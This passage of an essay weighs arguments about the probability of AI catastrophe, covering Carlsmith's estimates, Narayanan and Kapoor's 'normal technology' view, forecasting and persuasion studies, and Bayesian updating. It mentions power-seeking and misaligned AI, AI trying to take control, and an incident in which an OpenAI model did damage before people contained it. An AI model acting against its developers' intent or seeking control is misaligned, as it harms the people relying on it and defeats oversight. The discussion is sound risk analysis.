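Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* works through a similar case, the fear that sending Ukraine new weapons would provoke a Russian nuclear strike. Suppose one theory gives each new weapon a 2% chance of provoking a strike, another gives it no chance, and the two seem equally likely at first. After three weapons and no strike, the probability of the first theory is

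0.98³ / (0.98³ + 1) ≈ 48.5%

so three false alarms have hardly weakened it. But if the first theory had given a 90% chance of a strike by then, its probability would have dropped to 9%. As with Christiano's forecast, a quiet year counts little against most warnings about AI, because they say only that a catastrophe could happen. The people who issue them can't claim much credit for having survived the test, either.

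Other skeptics, including some machine learning researchers, doubt that abstract theory can support strong conclusions without directly relevant data. A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that this may be the main disagreement among machine learning researchers.

Simple arithmetic gives them a point. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 by multiplying the probabilities of six conditions. The first was that people would be able to build advanced AI agents by then (65%), and each of the others assumed that the earlier ones held:

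0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%

No single condition is far-fetched, but all six together are unlikely. The product is sensitive to small changes in the estimates, and would be 8% if each of the first five figures were a tenth higher. A list of steps can also leave out other routes to the same disaster. Optimism depends on several conditions as well, since developers must notice a dangerous flaw, know how to fix it and not lose to a competitor who ignores it. A person who distrusts long arguments should therefore stay close to what she believed before hearing them, but two people who started with different beliefs would still disagree.

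### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more specific case against imminent catastrophe. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electricity did little for productivity, because owners first had to redesign their factories around it. Organizations adopt AI even more slowly where mistakes are dangerous. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests, then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

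On this view, slow adoption gives people time to find faults. If a robot stole paperclips because someone told it to fetch them quickly, people would stop using it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. Audits, monitoring and automatic shutoffs would catch other failures. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that confining powerful AI to a few licensed companies would create single points of failure, so a campaign for tight restrictions could raise the risk it was meant to reduce.

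Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intent, a "speculative" risk. By this they mean that further research could show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. More measurements later settled the question, but the 2% chance was a strong reason to make them. That a risk is speculative in this sense is a better reason to research it than to be unconcerned, and Narayanan and Kapoor do want governments to fund research on AI risks.

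They also describe only what they consider the median outcome, and they decline to give probabilities because there are no similar past cases of AI catastrophe and no precise model of it. A reader could accept that median and still think there is a 10% chance of something far worse.

The reply *AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. The Hugging Face incident partly supports that objection, because the OpenAI model did damage without any organization having to adopt it first. But people found and contained the damage, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

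They have since made clear that their optimism depends on several conditions. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they write that slow adoption doesn't protect against deliberate misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for hospitals and banks to reorganize. Safety from misuse then depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, and they want governments to strengthen power grids, hospitals and the screening of synthetic biology orders. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan adds that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

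That is a large exception, since many people who expect a catastrophe soon think it will follow such a break. Narayanan and Kapoor reported early evidence in August 2026, from two case studies, that AI agents couldn't yet do open-ended AI research, according to *At a glance*, the list of their essays. Evidence of this kind goes out of date quickly.

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that AI self-improvement would lead to runaway growth, mainly because good ideas become harder to find. By the late 2010s, for example, doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But AI that can do research adds researchers, and progress could still accelerate if their number grew faster than the difficulty of the problems.

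### Two predictions that others can check

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They thought people were already close to the limit of what is possible at both.

AI has caught up in forecasting but has not clearly pulled ahead. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported about equal accuracy. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) avoids this problem by reporting on a live contest, in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance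 (*P* = 0.94). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20 points.

The evidence on persuasion looks worse for the prediction. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, in which AI systems were more persuasive than championship debaters and more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. Narayanan and Kapoor had already said that donations are a poor test, since people often give to charity willingly, so these results don't contradict their exact prediction. But they had also argued that human slowness doesn't matter in most tasks, and in these experiments AI's advantage seemed to come from supplying more information faster. Coached experts could tie with an AI that had to write at human speed and length.

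These results weaken one reason for expecting people to stay in control. They don't show that AI will try to take control, and a person who thinks it won't can still defend a low estimate.

### What proof of a bias would show

Suppose psychologists proved that people can't perceive a danger like AI properly. It would be tempting to conclude that the danger is greater than people think, but Bayes' rule shows why this doesn't follow:

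odds of danger, given calm = odds before × (chance of calm if the danger is real / chance of calm if it isn't)

Start with a 10% chance that AI is dangerous, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose people would stay calm about a safe technology 90% of the time and about a dangerous one 60% of the time. Their calm is then mildly reassuring:

1/9 × 0.6/0.9 ≈ 0.074

which is a probability of about 7%. Now the psychologists show that people would stay calm 90% of the time even if the danger were real. The two chances are equal, calm is no evidence either way, and the estimate returns to 10%. It could rise above 10% only if people were calmer about real dangers than about imaginary ones.

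Proof of a bias can therefore remove a reason for feeling safe, but it can't replace evidence about AI. Someone who considered AI safe because nobody seemed worried should raise her estimate of the risk. But if she reached that conclusion by studying how AI systems work, proof of the bias gives her no reason to change it, unless the bias also distorted her study.

The same rule applies to alarm. If people would fear AI whether or not it was dangerous, their fear is evidence of neither danger nor safety. Dread of new technologies and the persuasiveness of detailed stories are reasons to expect some excess fear.

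People may also neglect probability when an outcome is frightening. In a hypothetical choice Rottenstreich and Hsee described in 2001, the typical person would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid the same chances of losing $20, the typical person would pay $1 and $18. Later researchers attributed part of the contrast to the difficulty of pricing a shock in dollars. If people respond to the risk of AI catastrophe as they did to the shock, those who think it has a 1% chance may worry almost as much as those who consider it nearly certain.

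Nobody has measured these biases and the opposing ones on a common scale, so we can't add them up to find out whether the public worries too much or too little.

### Beliefs held in the abstract

Carlsmith thinks people can catch themselves discounting AI risk without knowing how large the risk is. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), he recalls years in which he took the danger seriously but couldn't feel it. When he thought about nuclear war, he pictured charred cities. When he asked a colleague how to picture AI killing everyone, the answer was "whirling knives". He compares his experience to that of young men who go to war knowing that the trenches will be awful but grasp what that means only when they get there. As AI improved, he became more frightened, even though he had expected the progress.

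Probability theory limits how often this should happen. If a person's beliefs are consistent, her estimate today equals the average of the estimates she expects to hold later, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose her estimate is *p*, and there is a chance *q* that new evidence will multiply it by *x*. Then

*q* × *xp* ≤ *p*, so *q* ≤ 1/*x*

Someone who puts the risk at 1% should see at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10%. Carlsmith applies this to Thorstad, who once put the risk at one in five million. That leaves at most a one-in-10,000 chance of ever seeing evidence that would raise the figure to 0.2%. (Thorstad has since called his number "too generous" and doubts that estimating AI risk makes sense at all.)

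Carlsmith's main example concerns GPT-6, which was then hypothetical. A person thinks there is an 80% chance that it will be frighteningly capable. Considering this from a distance, she puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% if it is and 10% if it isn't:

0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10% = 18%

But if she would say 50% on meeting such a system, her estimate today should be 42%. Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. In 2021 he put the risk at 5% and the chance of advanced AI agents at 65%, which implied a risk of only about 8% if such systems arrived. He realized he would be much more afraid than that when facing one, and soon more than doubled his estimate.

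Growing worry can be reasonable. Carlsmith describes a boat on a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead. If there is a waterfall, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill the passengers, so their risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile downstream will say so. If the passengers get there and see no sign, their risk rises to 10%, as they knew it probably would. Someone who thinks advanced AI is likely but probably safe should likewise become somewhat more worried as it approaches. She shouldn't jump from 8% to 50% unless she has learned something surprising.

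The mathematics is sound, but it shows only that two estimates conflict, not which one is wrong. A nervous flyer knows that a crash will seem likely to her once she is on the plane, but that is no reason to raise her estimate at home. Carlsmith acknowledges this, and trusts his future self more because he will have seen more evidence by then. That is reasonable when the new system provides new evidence, but less so when it only makes the risk more vivid.

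Carlsmith's account of why people discount the risk has less support. He bases it mostly on his own experience, and large replications found that distance has little or no effect on how abstractly people think. In polls, many more Americans say they are concerned about human survival than say extinction is likely, which is close to the opposite of the pattern he describes. But people who tell a pollster they are concerned may not be afraid, and Carlsmith was writing mainly about people who already accept the argument.

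Forecasters could test his idea on themselves. Experts on the LEAP panel have given a median 10% chance of an AI catastrophe this century if AI matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030. If that happens and the same experts then say 30%, without having learned anything else alarming, they were probably underrating a danger they had described correctly years before. An unchanged estimate would mean they had already taken the danger into account.
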